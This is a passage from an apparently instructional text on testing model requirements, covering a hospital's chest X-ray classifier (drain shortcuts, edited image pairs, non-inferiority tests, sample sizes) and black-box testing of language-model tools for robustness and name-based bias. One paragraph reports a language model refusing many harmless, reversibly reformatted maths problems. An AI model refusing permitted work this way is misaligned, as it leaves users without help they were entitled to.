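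Other fields have even less physics to draw on. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted features that predict which texts people prefer. They tested whether each feature carried information from outside the text, such as the time of posting, and whether it was correlated with other features. They also had a language model judge whether the feature was valuable at all, a judgment about quality that cannot be made from correlations.

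Whether a model may rely on a chest drain depends on the model's purpose. A drain is good evidence that a patient has had a collapsed lung, so a researcher counting past cases in an archive could reasonably let a model use it. The hospital group cannot, because its model has to work on patients who have not yet been treated with a drain. The group records this reason beside R3 so that a later team with a different use for the model can check whether it still applies.

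Forbidding a model to rely on a factor can also exclude useful information that depends on that factor. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A model invariant to enthusiasm would have to ignore the extra detail, even if that detail predicted helpfulness in every setting.

### What attribution maps leave open

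An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output. It is quick to make and can suggest what to test. However, a chest drain often lies in the same space as the trapped air, so a highlighted patch there could mean that the model relies on the drain or on the lung's edge. The map also does not show whether the model would still flag the image if the drain were removed. Signs of sex or age may be spread over the whole image, which can make reliance on them hard to see in a map.

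Averaging maps can hide a pattern that occurs in only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) compared each image's map with maps from two other models, one trained to predict the sensitive attribute and one trained on balanced data. They then grouped images with similar results. Across five datasets, including CheXpert, they found several patterns within a single dataset, and error rates differed between them.

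To test whether these regions mattered, they masked regions of the image or suppressed the corresponding features inside the model. Classification became much worse when they did this to regions that the maps had linked to the task. Such a test is more convincing than a map, but covering part of an X-ray with a blank square creates an image unlike any the model has seen. For R3, removing the drain and filling in realistic tissue is a better test.

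### Making and checking the image pairs for R3

The hospital group needs pairs in both directions, so it adds drains to images that have none and removes them from images that have one, for patients with and without a collapsed lung. All the images come from patients whose X-rays the engineers did not use for training.

Image generators can do this, but they may have learned the same correlation as the model under test. Pérez-García and colleagues found that image-editing software used to remove a collapsed lung could also remove the drain. Their method, RadEdit, uses one outline to mark the area to change and another to mark an area that must stay the same. The software may adjust the rest slightly to avoid a visible seam.

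The researchers edited chest X-rays to remove collapsed lungs but keep the drains, which produced 628 usable images of a kind that had been too rare to test. A model trained on CANDID-PTX was right on 93.3% of real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones. Poor editing could have caused such a drop, so they also tested a second model, trained on other data to outline both collapsed lungs and drains. It scored 93.7% on the real images and 81.7% on the edited ones. Flaws in the edits are therefore unlikely to explain most of the first model's failure, though they could explain some of the second's.

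For R3, a radiologist reverses the outlines, marking the drain as the area to change and the lung's edge and the space beyond it as the area to keep. Where the drain crosses the edge, no edit can change the drain and fully preserve the edge. The group excludes those images and reports how many there were, since the result may not apply to them.

Factors that affect the whole image need a different method. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes a generator that learned from chest X-rays how scanner type and recorded sex affect an image. The generator changes one of these factors and is meant to keep the patient's anatomy the same. The result depends on an assumed causal diagram in which scanner type and sex don't affect each other. A test of counterfactual fairness on X-rays would need such a generator, and someone would have to decide which bodily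 features should change along with sex.

*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) gives a useful standard for accepting an edit: the output must be usable, the requested change must be complete, nothing else may have changed, and the image must have no visible flaws. An edit has to meet all four conditions, because an editor that returned the original image would preserve everything else but fail to make the requested change. Two readers who did not know which method had produced each image judged 240 edits, and 93.3% passed after the readers settled their disagreements. Those edits added or removed diseases, so drains might be easier or harder to edit.

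Even that rate would be too low for R3 without a further check, because faults in 6.7% of the pairs could by themselves push more than 2% of cases across the alert threshold. Two radiologists therefore review every pair without seeing the model's scores, and the group discards any pair that fails. The radiologists also say whether they would give both images the same diagnosis.

Software can help with the review but cannot replace it. The drain detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* found every drain in its test set, so a similar detector could check edited images for traces of a tube. But *PRISM* (2025) reports that a classifier still detected medical devices after an editor had removed them, probably because the classifier had learned to associate devices with disease. Pérez-García and colleagues use a score from another model to discard poor edits, and warn that this model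 may be biased too.

The group adds three precautions:

- **Control edits.** The software makes a change of similar size that should not matter, such as redrawing a patch of shoulder. If 3% of cases cross the threshold after a drain edit and 2.5% after a control edit, the editing process itself is probably responsible for most of the crossings.
- **A separate editor for testing.** If the engineers train the model on edited images, the testers use different software. Otherwise the model could learn to ignore one program's drains and still rely on real ones. Guo and colleagues describe a similar trap, in which a repair scored a perfect 1.00 because the test removed the same objects that the repair had already removed.
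- **Some real pairs.** Staff sometimes take X-rays shortly before and after removing a drain from a patient whose lung has fully re-expanded. The patient's position will differ slightly, but the drain is real.

While planning the pairs, the group also finds a weakness in R3. In a sample of 1,000 cases with the usual 5% prevalence, 50 have a collapsed lung, and the 2% limit allows 20 cases to cross the threshold. All 20 could be collapsed lungs that the model flags with the drain in the image but not without it. If the model had flagged all 50 with the drain, it would then miss 40% of them without it and still meet the limit. The group therefore decides to apply the 2% limit separately to images with and without a collapsed lung.

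### Comparing real images by the size of the collapse

The group also wants a check that does not depend on edited images, so it looks for the independence pattern in real ones. Here a model that ignores drains completely can appear to rely on them. Doctors are more likely to insert a drain for a large collapse, and large collapses are easier to see. The model described earlier flags 95% of large collapses and 60% of small ones. Suppose that drains make no difference to these rates:

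| | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Large collapses flagged | 152 of 160 (95%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Small collapses flagged | 24 of 40 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All collapses flagged | 176 of 200 (88%) | 155 of 200 (77.5%) |

The overall gap of 10.5 points comes entirely from the sizes of the collapses. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory, which assumes that the part of the input unaffected by $Z$ is connected to $Z$ only in the ways their diagrams show. Here, the size of the collapse affects both the image and the decision to insert a drain. Training the model to remove the overall gap would push it to ignore useful evidence about size.

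Comparing only images that show collapses of similar size removes the false alarm in this example. Radiologists should judge the size from the X-ray itself, because a drain lets the lung re-expand, and a collapse that was large at diagnosis may be small by the time of the image. This shrinkage can also hide a model's reliance on drains. If treated collapses are smaller on the X-ray, the model may flag them as often as larger untreated ones, and the overall rates will look equal.

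Two size categories may be too coarse, since the large collapses with a drain could still be larger than the large ones without. The group therefore uses the edited pairs to decide whether the model meets R3. If the pairs show almost no effect but a gap remains within each size category on real images, the radiologists check whether the edited drains look realistic and whether the treated patients' X-rays differ in some other way.

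## Sample sizes, retraining and the pass or fail decision

The hospital group has its requirements and knows which kinds of X-ray it will test them on, but it still has to decide how many cases to collect and what result counts as a pass. Both decisions depend on whether the group presumes that the model meets a requirement or falls short of it until a test shows otherwise.

### The burden of proof

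An ordinary significance test favors the model. Applied to R2, it starts from the assumption that sensitivity is the same for women and men, and rejects that assumption only if the data would be unlikely under it. Suppose a test set contains 20 women and 20 men with collapsed lungs, and the model flags 15 of the women and 18 of the men. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 15 points about one time in five if sensitivity were equal (p ≈ 0.2). By the usual convention, this result is reported as "no significant difference", although the same data are compatible with a true gap of more than 30 points.

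The less data a team collects, the more likely it is to pass this test. A team with 100,000 cases of each sex can fail over a gap of half a point, which would be statistically significant even though R2 allows a gap of five points.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that a non-significant result can mean either that the things compared are equivalent or that the test had too little data. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies, published between 1992 and 1996, that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test had found no significant difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

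The suitable test for R2 is a non-inferiority test, which starts by assuming that the model breaks the requirement. If $d$ is men's sensitivity minus women's, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0: d > 0.05 \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: d \le 0.05$$

The model passes only if the testers can reject $H_0$. To do this, they calculate a confidence limit for the gap and check that it is within 5 points. They need a margin above zero because, as *Through the looking glass* explains for clinical trials, only an infinite sample could show that two quantities are exactly equal. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses the same kind of test to check that a classifier's estimated accuracy on new data is no more than a set margin below its accuracy on the test data.

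In draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices issued in January 2025, the US FDA similarly suggests comparing a confidence limit with a goal set in advance. It describes conclusions based only on the measured value as generally unacceptable for the main analysis.

The limit still needs a justification. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), a developer's paper that uses tests of this kind to compare demographic groups, puts its margin in context by citing CAP-IT, a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia that allowed a difference of 8 points. The trial supports using the procedure, but the difference it accepted between two courses of antibiotics is weak evidence for how much difference to accept between groups of people in some other task.

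With the burden of proof reversed, a failed test can mean either that the model is bad or that the sample was too small to tell. In *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (2020), the limit on the gap between groups was 0.05. One image model had a measured gap of only 0.012 but failed because the sample was too small to certify it.

### How many cases each test needs

The sample has to be large enough that a model that breaks the requirement passes at most 5% of the time (95% one-sided confidence), while a model that meets it comfortably usually passes. The chance that the second model passes is the test's power, which the hospital group sets at 80%, a common convention. To calculate power, the group has to guess how good the model really is.

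For R1, it guesses a true sensitivity of 0.90. A sensitivity $p$ measured on $n$ cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. To keep out models at 0.85, the pass mark must lie 1.645 standard errors above 0.85. For a model at 0.90 to pass 80% of the time, the pass mark must lie 0.842 standard errors below 0.90. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15} + 0.842\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.10}}{0.90 - 0.85}\right)^2 \approx 283$$

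The pass mark is then 251 of 283, or 88.7%.

R2 needs more cases because both sensitivities are uncertain. If both are truly 0.90, the number for each sex is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.10)}{0.05^2} \approx 446$$

This number depends heavily on the guess that there is no gap. If the true figures were 0.90 for men and 0.88 for women, the model would still meet R2, but it would pass a test of this size only about 42% of the time. The group would need about 1,340 cases of each sex to bring that back up to 80%. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), which derives sample sizes for tests of this kind, also finds that tight margins require much larger samples.

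R3 allows at most 2% of cases to cross the alert threshold when the drain changes. The simplest rule is to pass the model only if no case crosses. A model with a true rate of 2% gets through $n$ pairs without a crossing with probability $0.98^n$, so the group needs

$$0.98^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

or 149 pairs. This rule is hard on the model, which has an 80% chance of passing only if its true rate is about 0.15% or lower. The group could allow one crossing in 236 pairs or two in 313, but it has to choose before seeing any results. It also decided earlier to apply the limit separately to images with and without a collapsed lung, so it needs 149 pairs of each kind. A random sample of 149 images would contain only about seven collapsed lungs.

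At a prevalence of 5%, the group has to search 20 X-rays for every true case:

| Requirement | Cases needed | X-rays to search |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 283 collapsed lungs on portable scanners | 5,660 portable X-rays |
| R2 | 446 women and 446 men with a collapsed lung | 8,920 of women and 8,920 of men |
| R3 | 149 image pairs with a collapsed lung and 149 without | 2,980 for the pairs with a collapsed lung |

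The figures for R2 assume the same prevalence in both sexes. If prevalence were 8% in men and 2% in women, as in the earlier invented results, the group would need 5,575 X-rays of men and 22,300 of women. The group should plan to collect more X-rays than these calculations require, because R1 and R2 count only those taken before anyone inserted a drain, and faulty edits will rule out some of the pairs for R3.

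Portable X-rays collected for R1 can also count towards R2. Several X-rays of one patient are less useful than the same number from different patients, because a model that misses a collapse in one X-ray will often miss it in the next. If each patient supplies $m$ images and the correlation between results on the same patient is $\rho$, the number of images needed grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With two images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, R1 would need 425 images. The FDA's draft warns that ignoring such correlations can make confidence intervals too narrow. The hospital group uses one X-ray per patient.

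The same draft describes a stricter confidence level than the group's. Its usual 95% two-sided interval leaves a 2.5% risk on each side, while the group accepts 5%. At 2.5%, R1 would need 363 cases, R2 would need 566 of each sex, and R3 would need 183 pairs of each kind.

### The results for the X-ray model

The engineers freeze the model and the alert threshold, and the testers run the three tests. The results are invented:

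| | Result | 95% confidence limit | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 256 of 283 flagged (90.5%) | At least 87.2% | At least 85% | Pass |
| R2 | 392 of 446 women (87.9%) and 401 of 446 men (89.9%) flagged | Gap of at most 5.5 points | At most 5 points | Fail |
| R3 | No crossings in either set of 149 pairs | At most 1.99% in each set | At most 2% | Pass |

For R2, women's sensitivity is 2 points below men's, and the lower confidence limit for the difference is

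$$(0.879 - 0.899) - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.879 \times 0.121}{446} + \frac{0.899 \times 0.101}{446}} \approx -0.055$$

The true gap could therefore be as large as 5.5 points, so the group cannot say with 95% confidence that it is within 5. An ordinary significance test on the same numbers shows no significant difference between the sexes (p ≈ 0.34), and a team relying on that test would have released the model.

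The group lacks evidence that the gap is small enough, but the result does not show that the model treats women unfairly. At the other end of the range, the model could be 1.4 points more sensitive for women. The model also meets the floor of 0.85 that the group added for each sex, although the lower limit for women is only 0.851.

The pass on R3 is narrow too. At the stricter 2.5% level, 149 pairs without a crossing would show only that the rate is below about 2.4%, so the model would fail R3, though it would still pass R1.

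### Combining the verdicts

The hospital group releases the model only if it passes every test, so the group does not need to make each test stricter to correct for running several. Researchers often make that correction because running several tests normally increases the chance of a mistake. Here, a model that breaks R2 must pass the R2 test to be released, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the other tests can only lower that figure. The FDA's 2017 draft guidance on trials with several measures uses the term "co-primary" endpoints for main measures on which a medicine must succeed every time, and lists them among the cases that need no statistical adjustment.

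The cost falls on good models. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is

$$0.80^3 = 0.512$$

Nearly half of such models would fail at least one test by bad luck. The group's tests are not fully independent because they share some X-rays. Depending on how the results are related, the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The floor for each sex and the limits on false flags give a good model more chances to fail.

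To raise the overall power to 80%, each of three independent tests needs a power of about 93%. R1 would then need 422 cases, and R2 would need 696 cases of each sex. The group should do this calculation before it collects data. Otherwise, if the model fails by chance, the group will have to relax a requirement or test again.

### Testing again on the same images

If the engineers change the model after a failure, the easiest way to test the new version is to reuse the same X-rays. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways that repeated testing lets bad versions through. A team may pick the highest-scoring of several versions, whose score is probably too high by chance. It may run so many tests that a bad version eventually passes by chance. Later versions may also fit the particular test images, because earlier results on those images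 shaped them.

New X-rays prevent only the last of these. If five successive versions all break a requirement and each is tested on new X-rays, the chance that at least one passes can still reach 23%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore freezes each version before collecting a new sample and divides the permitted error across all versions and measures.

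New samples of nearly 18,000 X-rays are expensive, so Sun and colleagues developed a way to reuse one test set safely. Their system, REUSE, tells the developers only which version, if any, it accepted. Suppose that the hospital group did this and stopped at the first pass. Before the third attempt, the engineers would know only that the first two had failed. Any other test set that produced two failures would have led them to the same third version, so the test images could influence that version only through the two verdicts. The group could then limit the total risk by giving attempt $t$ a share of the 5%:

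$$\delta_t = \frac{0.05}{t(t+1)}$$

This allows 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third, and the total never exceeds 5%. More detailed feedback makes the limits on later attempts much stricter. If the engineers also learn which of the three requirements failed, each failed attempt has seven possible outcomes. The second attempt's share must then be split among all seven, which cuts it from 0.83% to 0.12% for each.

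Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a language model that repeatedly modified a program for classifying types of forest. The usual method keeps whichever change scores best on the test set. With a test set of 2,000 examples, it accepted about 13 changes in each 200-round run. Across 30 runs, 75 of the accepted changes, or nearly 20%, brought no improvement on separate data. REUSE accepted about three changes per run, and all of them brought an improvement on the separate data. Its final program improved by 7.02 points, compared with 7.04 for the usual method. Applying an ordinary 5% significance test to each change cut the number of accepted changes that brought no improvement from 75 to four, so much of the benefit comes from having any statistical test at all. The experiment covered only one task.

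It is less clear how much reuse matters in ordinary practice. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite a study of more than 100 machine learning competitions that found little severe overfitting to reused test sets. They argue that this may not hold when developers see results on several criteria. In deliberate attacks on four language model benchmarks, the attacker came first on the reused data but not on separate data in 49% of trials when it saw only new records on a single combined score, and in 95% when it saw scores on several tasks. The attacks show that the weakness exists, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often it affects normal development. A team with separate requirements for robustness, fairness and causal reliance is still in the riskier position, because it sees several scores.

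The FDA's 2022 guidance on software that marks abnormalities in medical images discourages reusing test cases, but lists precautions for companies that do. They should draw test cases at random from a growing collection, limit how often they use each case, log every access, and let developers see only summary results. They should also report performance separately on reused and new cases, since a better score on the reused ones suggests that the software has adapted to them. The guidance does not cover software that prioritises patients, such as the X-ray model, but the precautions suit that software equally well.

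The hospital group's first test used up the entire 5% risk it allowed for passing a model that doesn't meet the requirement, so it needs new X-rays to test again. Even with new X-rays, the risk of wrongly passing a model at least once in the two attempts is nearly 10%.

### Groups too small to judge

The group also wants to know how the model performs in each of the eight combinations of scanner, position and exposure. If the 283 cases for R1 divide evenly, each combination has about 35. The model would have to flag at least 34 of them to show a sensitivity of at least 0.85, and a model with a true sensitivity of 0.90 would do that only about 12% of the time. Testing each combination separately with 80% power would take 283 cases per combination, or more than 45,000 portable X-rays in total.

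Real audits face the same problem. *KAISEN* (2026) divided the patients in its benchmark into 78 groups with a median size of 308. The smallest group, Black patients without insurance, had 30. If 5% of patients had a collapsed lung, a group of 308 would include about 15 cases. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), the power of the tests fell sharply as the groups became more specific, because combining attributes quickly reduces the number of people with and without the outcome in each group. The usual formulas also became unreliable in very small groups, so even a significant result there needs caution.

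*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* use ordinary large-sample intervals for big groups and Bayesian intervals for small ones. A Bayesian interval combines a starting assumption about the rates with the observed counts to give a range that probably contains the true value. For a group of 15 cases, this range is more trustworthy than one from a large-sample formula, but it will still be wide and will depend partly on the starting assumption.

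*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* then checks whether the interval contains zero, which again passes the model when the evidence is inconclusive. The smaller the group, the more likely its interval is to contain zero. A team that wants to verify a requirement should instead check whether the whole interval is within the limit.

Corrections for multiple tests can create the same problem. *meval* (2025), a set of software tools for comparing groups, notes that the number of tests quickly becomes very large if a team tests every pair of groups. Eight groups make 28 pairs. To guard against false alarms, its correction requires stronger evidence of each difference, which suits a search for problems. But if a team treated "no difference found" as a pass, adding more groups would make passing easier. *meval* also warns against choosing which groups to test after looking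 at the results.

Sometimes no realistic sample is large enough. The former patient's question led to a draft requirement that sensitivity for people with a marked spinal curve be within 5 percentage points of sensitivity for others. If one patient in a hundred has such a curve, testing this would take about 223 collapsed lungs among patients with the curve, and so about 446,000 X-rays, even with unlimited other patients for comparison. The group can still report the sensitivity, with its interval, for the cases it finds, but it should record the requirement as undecided.

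### Retraining to see what varies

The verdicts on R1 to R3 apply to one finished model. Because the group's pipeline may be underspecified, the same code and data could produce another model with the same held-out score but different verdicts. To check for this, D'Amour and colleagues propose retraining the model several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed. The team confirms that the retrained models have nearly equal held-out scores, then runs the stress tests on each one and examines how the results vary.

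It should compare the size of the variation with the variation in held-out scores or with some outside reference. For example, D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT and scored them on a test of social stereotypes. The scores varied by 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, which differed in size, design and training data.

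The team should also check whether the held-out score predicts the stress result. If copies with slightly better held-out scores also do better on the stress test, the team can choose the copy with the best held-out score, as usual. D'Amour and colleagues measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the copies in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The last check is whether the differences between copies are systematic or only noise from a small test group.

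The experiment on photographs of skin conditions shows why this matters. Ten copies of a model varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall, especially in types II and IV of the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). To see whether noise could explain this, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the photographs, which turned each type into a random group of the same size. They then calculated how often a random group showed at least as much variation as the real one:

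| Skin type | Photographs | p |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

The variation in type II looked large, but random groups of 437 photographs varied as much 29% of the time. Only type IV showed signs of a real difference between copies. The evidence for it is weak, because with four skin types there is roughly a one in nine chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.03 by luck. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory. If the burden is to show that the copies are equally accurate for patients with type II skin, the type II result does not meet it.

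The evidence is stronger in their experiment on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained BERT from scratch five times on general text, then trained each copy 20 times on the task. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Some stress tests added spelling mistakes or meaningless phrases to the sentences. Others used pairs that share many words even though one does not follow from the other. The models' scores varied much more on most of these tests.

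The standard score was a poor predictor of which models would do well on the stress tests. For nine of the 12 tests, the rank correlation between the standard score and the stress test score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words, it was 0.07. The highest correlations, about 0.4, were for spelling mistakes. Models that did well on one stress test did not reliably do well on another.

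Part of the variation came from pretraining. On many stress tests, models fine-tuned from the same copy of BERT performed more like each other than like the rest. A team that downloads a pretrained model and repeats only the fine-tuning with new seeds will therefore miss some of the possible variation.

### One model or a training procedure

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result describes an individual trained model and is weak evidence about the method that produced it. The hospital group can therefore support the claim "this model meets R1" without retraining anything. It needs several copies retrained with different seeds to support claims about the method, such as "our training method ignores chest drains" or "adding more X-rays of women reduces the gap", because a single copy's result could be due to its seed.

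The group may need more copies than it expects. If ten copies all pass R1, it can be 95% confident only that at least 74% of future copies would pass the same test. To be equally confident of at least 90%, it needs 29 passes in a row. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared its models over five retrainings and reported no significance test, because five are too few for a meaningful one. It had set its limit on acceptable differences, 0.005 in AUC, at about the size of the variation between seeds. With a much smaller limit, the result could easily depend on the seed.

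Testing more copies of the model does not make up for having too few patients. If all ten copies are tested on the same 283 collapsed lungs, and those cases happen to be unusually easy, every copy's score will be too high.

A team that retrains a model may also be tempted to test every copy and release the best. If ten copies all violated R2 and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass could reach 40%. The hospital group may compare copies on development images, but it has to choose one before the final test. The result applies only to that copy. If the engineers retrain it on next year's X-rays, the new model must pass the tests itself, even if the code hasn't changed.

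## Requirements for systems built on language models

The hospital group trained the X-ray model itself, so it could question the archive staff, keep some X-rays out of training and decide when to retrain. An organisation that builds on a supplier's general language model lacks most of this control. It cannot see the history of the training data. Users can type anything, so nobody can list the possible inputs. The supplier's published scores cover many tasks, but perhaps not the organisation's own. The supplier may also change the model at any time.

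Suppose the hospital group wants a second tool for its reading list. Every X-ray arrives with a request note in which a doctor explains why the patient needs the X-ray. The tool sends the note to a purchased language model, which returns "urgent" or "routine". The group cannot inspect the model, but it can still state what the tool must do with these notes, send test notes to the tool and check the outputs.

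These requirements apply to the whole tool, including the instructions sent to the model with each note (the prompt), the settings and the surrounding code, because these parts can affect the results. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 11 language models short cases to decide, such as loan applications, then changed a detail that should not matter and counted how often the decision changed. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it changed in 5.3% of cases. When the model only extracted the facts and a fixed program made the decision, the figure fell to 0.2%. The same redesign seems to have made OpenAI's GPT-5.2 worse, raising its figure from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted facts inconsistently. A team therefore has to test a design with the model it will use.

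### CheckList and its successors

Much of this testing from outside follows CheckList, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. They borrowed from software engineering the practice of testing a program without looking inside it, and described three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with a known answer. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and expects the same answer, which is an informal check of counterfactual invariance. A directional expectation test changes something that should matter and expects the answer to move in a particular way. For the request notes, the tests could look like this:

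| Type of test | Test note | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "Sudden chest pain, struggling to breathe" | Urgent |
| Invariance | The same note, reworded or with typing errors | Urgent |
| Invariance | The same note with "parked in bay 14" added | Urgent |
| Invariance | The same note with a different patient's name | Urgent |
| Directional expectation | "No symptoms, check before knee operation" in place of the symptoms | Routine |

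Ribeiro and colleagues made many of their test cases by filling in sentence templates. More recent tests, such as Ravuru and Srivastava's, often have a language model write the variants. The wording is more varied, but someone has to catch faulty rewrites. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) discards a rewrite if either of two judges rejects it, and runs each accepted rewrite four times. It found no reliable change in four models' choices across 262 reworded prompts, but warns that other rewordings could have an effect.

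### Rewording, formatting and needless numbers

Typing errors can still lower the scores of capable models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. For each kind of change, they took the largest drop in accuracy on each benchmark and averaged the six:

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
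|---|---|---|
| Typing and spacing errors | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |

Newer models have replaced both. The figures may also overstate the typical effect, because they use the worst result in each group and come from single runs. The paraphrases may be too easy, since a language model wrote them and could have tidied the wording. Real request notes are full of abbreviations and half-sentences, so the hospital group asks doctors to reword the test notes.

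Unusual formatting can also make a model refuse to answer. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote competition maths problems in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling every word backwards, and told the models how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely coped, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the rewritten problems. Doctors' notes won't be altered in this way, but a requirement must still specify how testers should count a refusal. The group's software treats any reply other than "urgent" or "routine" as urgent, and the testers report how often it does so.

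Irrelevant facts are a harder test, because the model has to work out that they are irrelevant. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, added needless numbers to 500 maths problems. One problem defines a function $f(x)$ and asks for $f(-2)+f(-1)+f(0)$. The altered version also states that $a=7$ and $b=-5$, although neither letter appears anywhere else. If $A$ is accuracy on the original problems and $A'$ is accuracy on the altered ones, the measure is the relative drop:

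$$\Delta = \frac{A - A'}{A}$$

The newest results on this measure come from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, who tested five open-weight models (which anyone can download) on five sets of maths problems. Average accuracy fell from 65.2% to 53.7%, a relative drop of 17.6%.

The leading commercial models do much better. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences from other problems, with their numbers, into school-level maths problems. One such sentence reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 97.4% to 95.7%. When the inserted sentences outnumbered the original ones by two to one, accuracy was 93.9%. On harder competition problems, the same ratio reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 80.7%, a relative drop of 9%.

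For models released since then, the closest evidence is from logic problems with irrelevant rules, in *QMFOL* (2026). Accuracy fell as the number of irrelevant rules grew:

| Model | Highest to lowest accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% to 98.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.3% to 96.4% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% to 76.6% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% to 54.7% | 19.6% |

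GPT-5.4 appears twice because its result depends heavily on how much reasoning the user allows. An organisation that reduces reasoning after the tests to save money has, in effect, released a different system. The operating domain should also name the languages that users will write in, because the input language affects results too. In *DAGGER* (2026), adding irrelevant quantities to Bangla maths problems lowered even reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20 points.

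As with the image classifiers, a model can show a small drop in accuracy and still perform poorly. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, a prompt that asked for very brief reasoning gave a drop of only 2.4%, but accuracy on the original problems was 52.2%. Editing the models' internal weights gave almost the same drop, 2.5%, with an accuracy of 67.2%. The hospital group therefore sets a minimum, as it did in R1. The tool must mark at least 95% of urgent notes as urgent, on both the original and the altered notes.

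Testers also need a control to find out what causes a drop in performance. Sun and colleagues inserted sentences without numbers, which barely affected most models when added in small amounts. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) used filler clauses with the same length and numbers as the distracting clauses, but worded so that they did not suggest a calculation. If the filler does not lower performance, neither the extra length nor the numbers alone can explain the drop.

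### Matched applications that differ in a name

Testers can check whether a system treats people differently by sending it two copies of an application that differ only in the applicant's name. Economists have long used this method on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied it to 14 language models.

The researchers took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and invented four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name distinctively common among Black Americans and the other a name distinctively common among white Americans. The researchers gave each model one application at a time, and it answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. They then subtracted the share of "yes" answers for Black applicants from the share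 for white applicants. Because four pairs shared each advertisement, they calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole advertisements.

The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured them, and nine significantly favoured Black applicants. These are the results for the four models released in 2026:

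| Model | Gap (white minus Black) | 95% interval | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 points | −0.48 to 0.21 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 points | −0.87 to −0.47 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04 points | −1.32 to −0.73 | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 points | −1.91 to −1.29 | 5.9% |

A requirement like R2, which limits the gap in only one direction, could have missed every significant gap in the newer models. With a limit of 1 point in either direction, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma would pass, although Gemma's gap is statistically significant. GLM-5.1 would fail, and Qwen would fail because its interval extends beyond the limit.

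GPT-5.4-mini has the smallest gap but the most pairs with different answers, about one in 14. In 871 pairs only the white applicant got an interview, and in 904 only the Black applicant did, so the differences nearly cancelled out on average. Some of those applications were probably borderline, and any new name might have changed the answer. Comparing two names from the same group would show how many of the changes are related to race.

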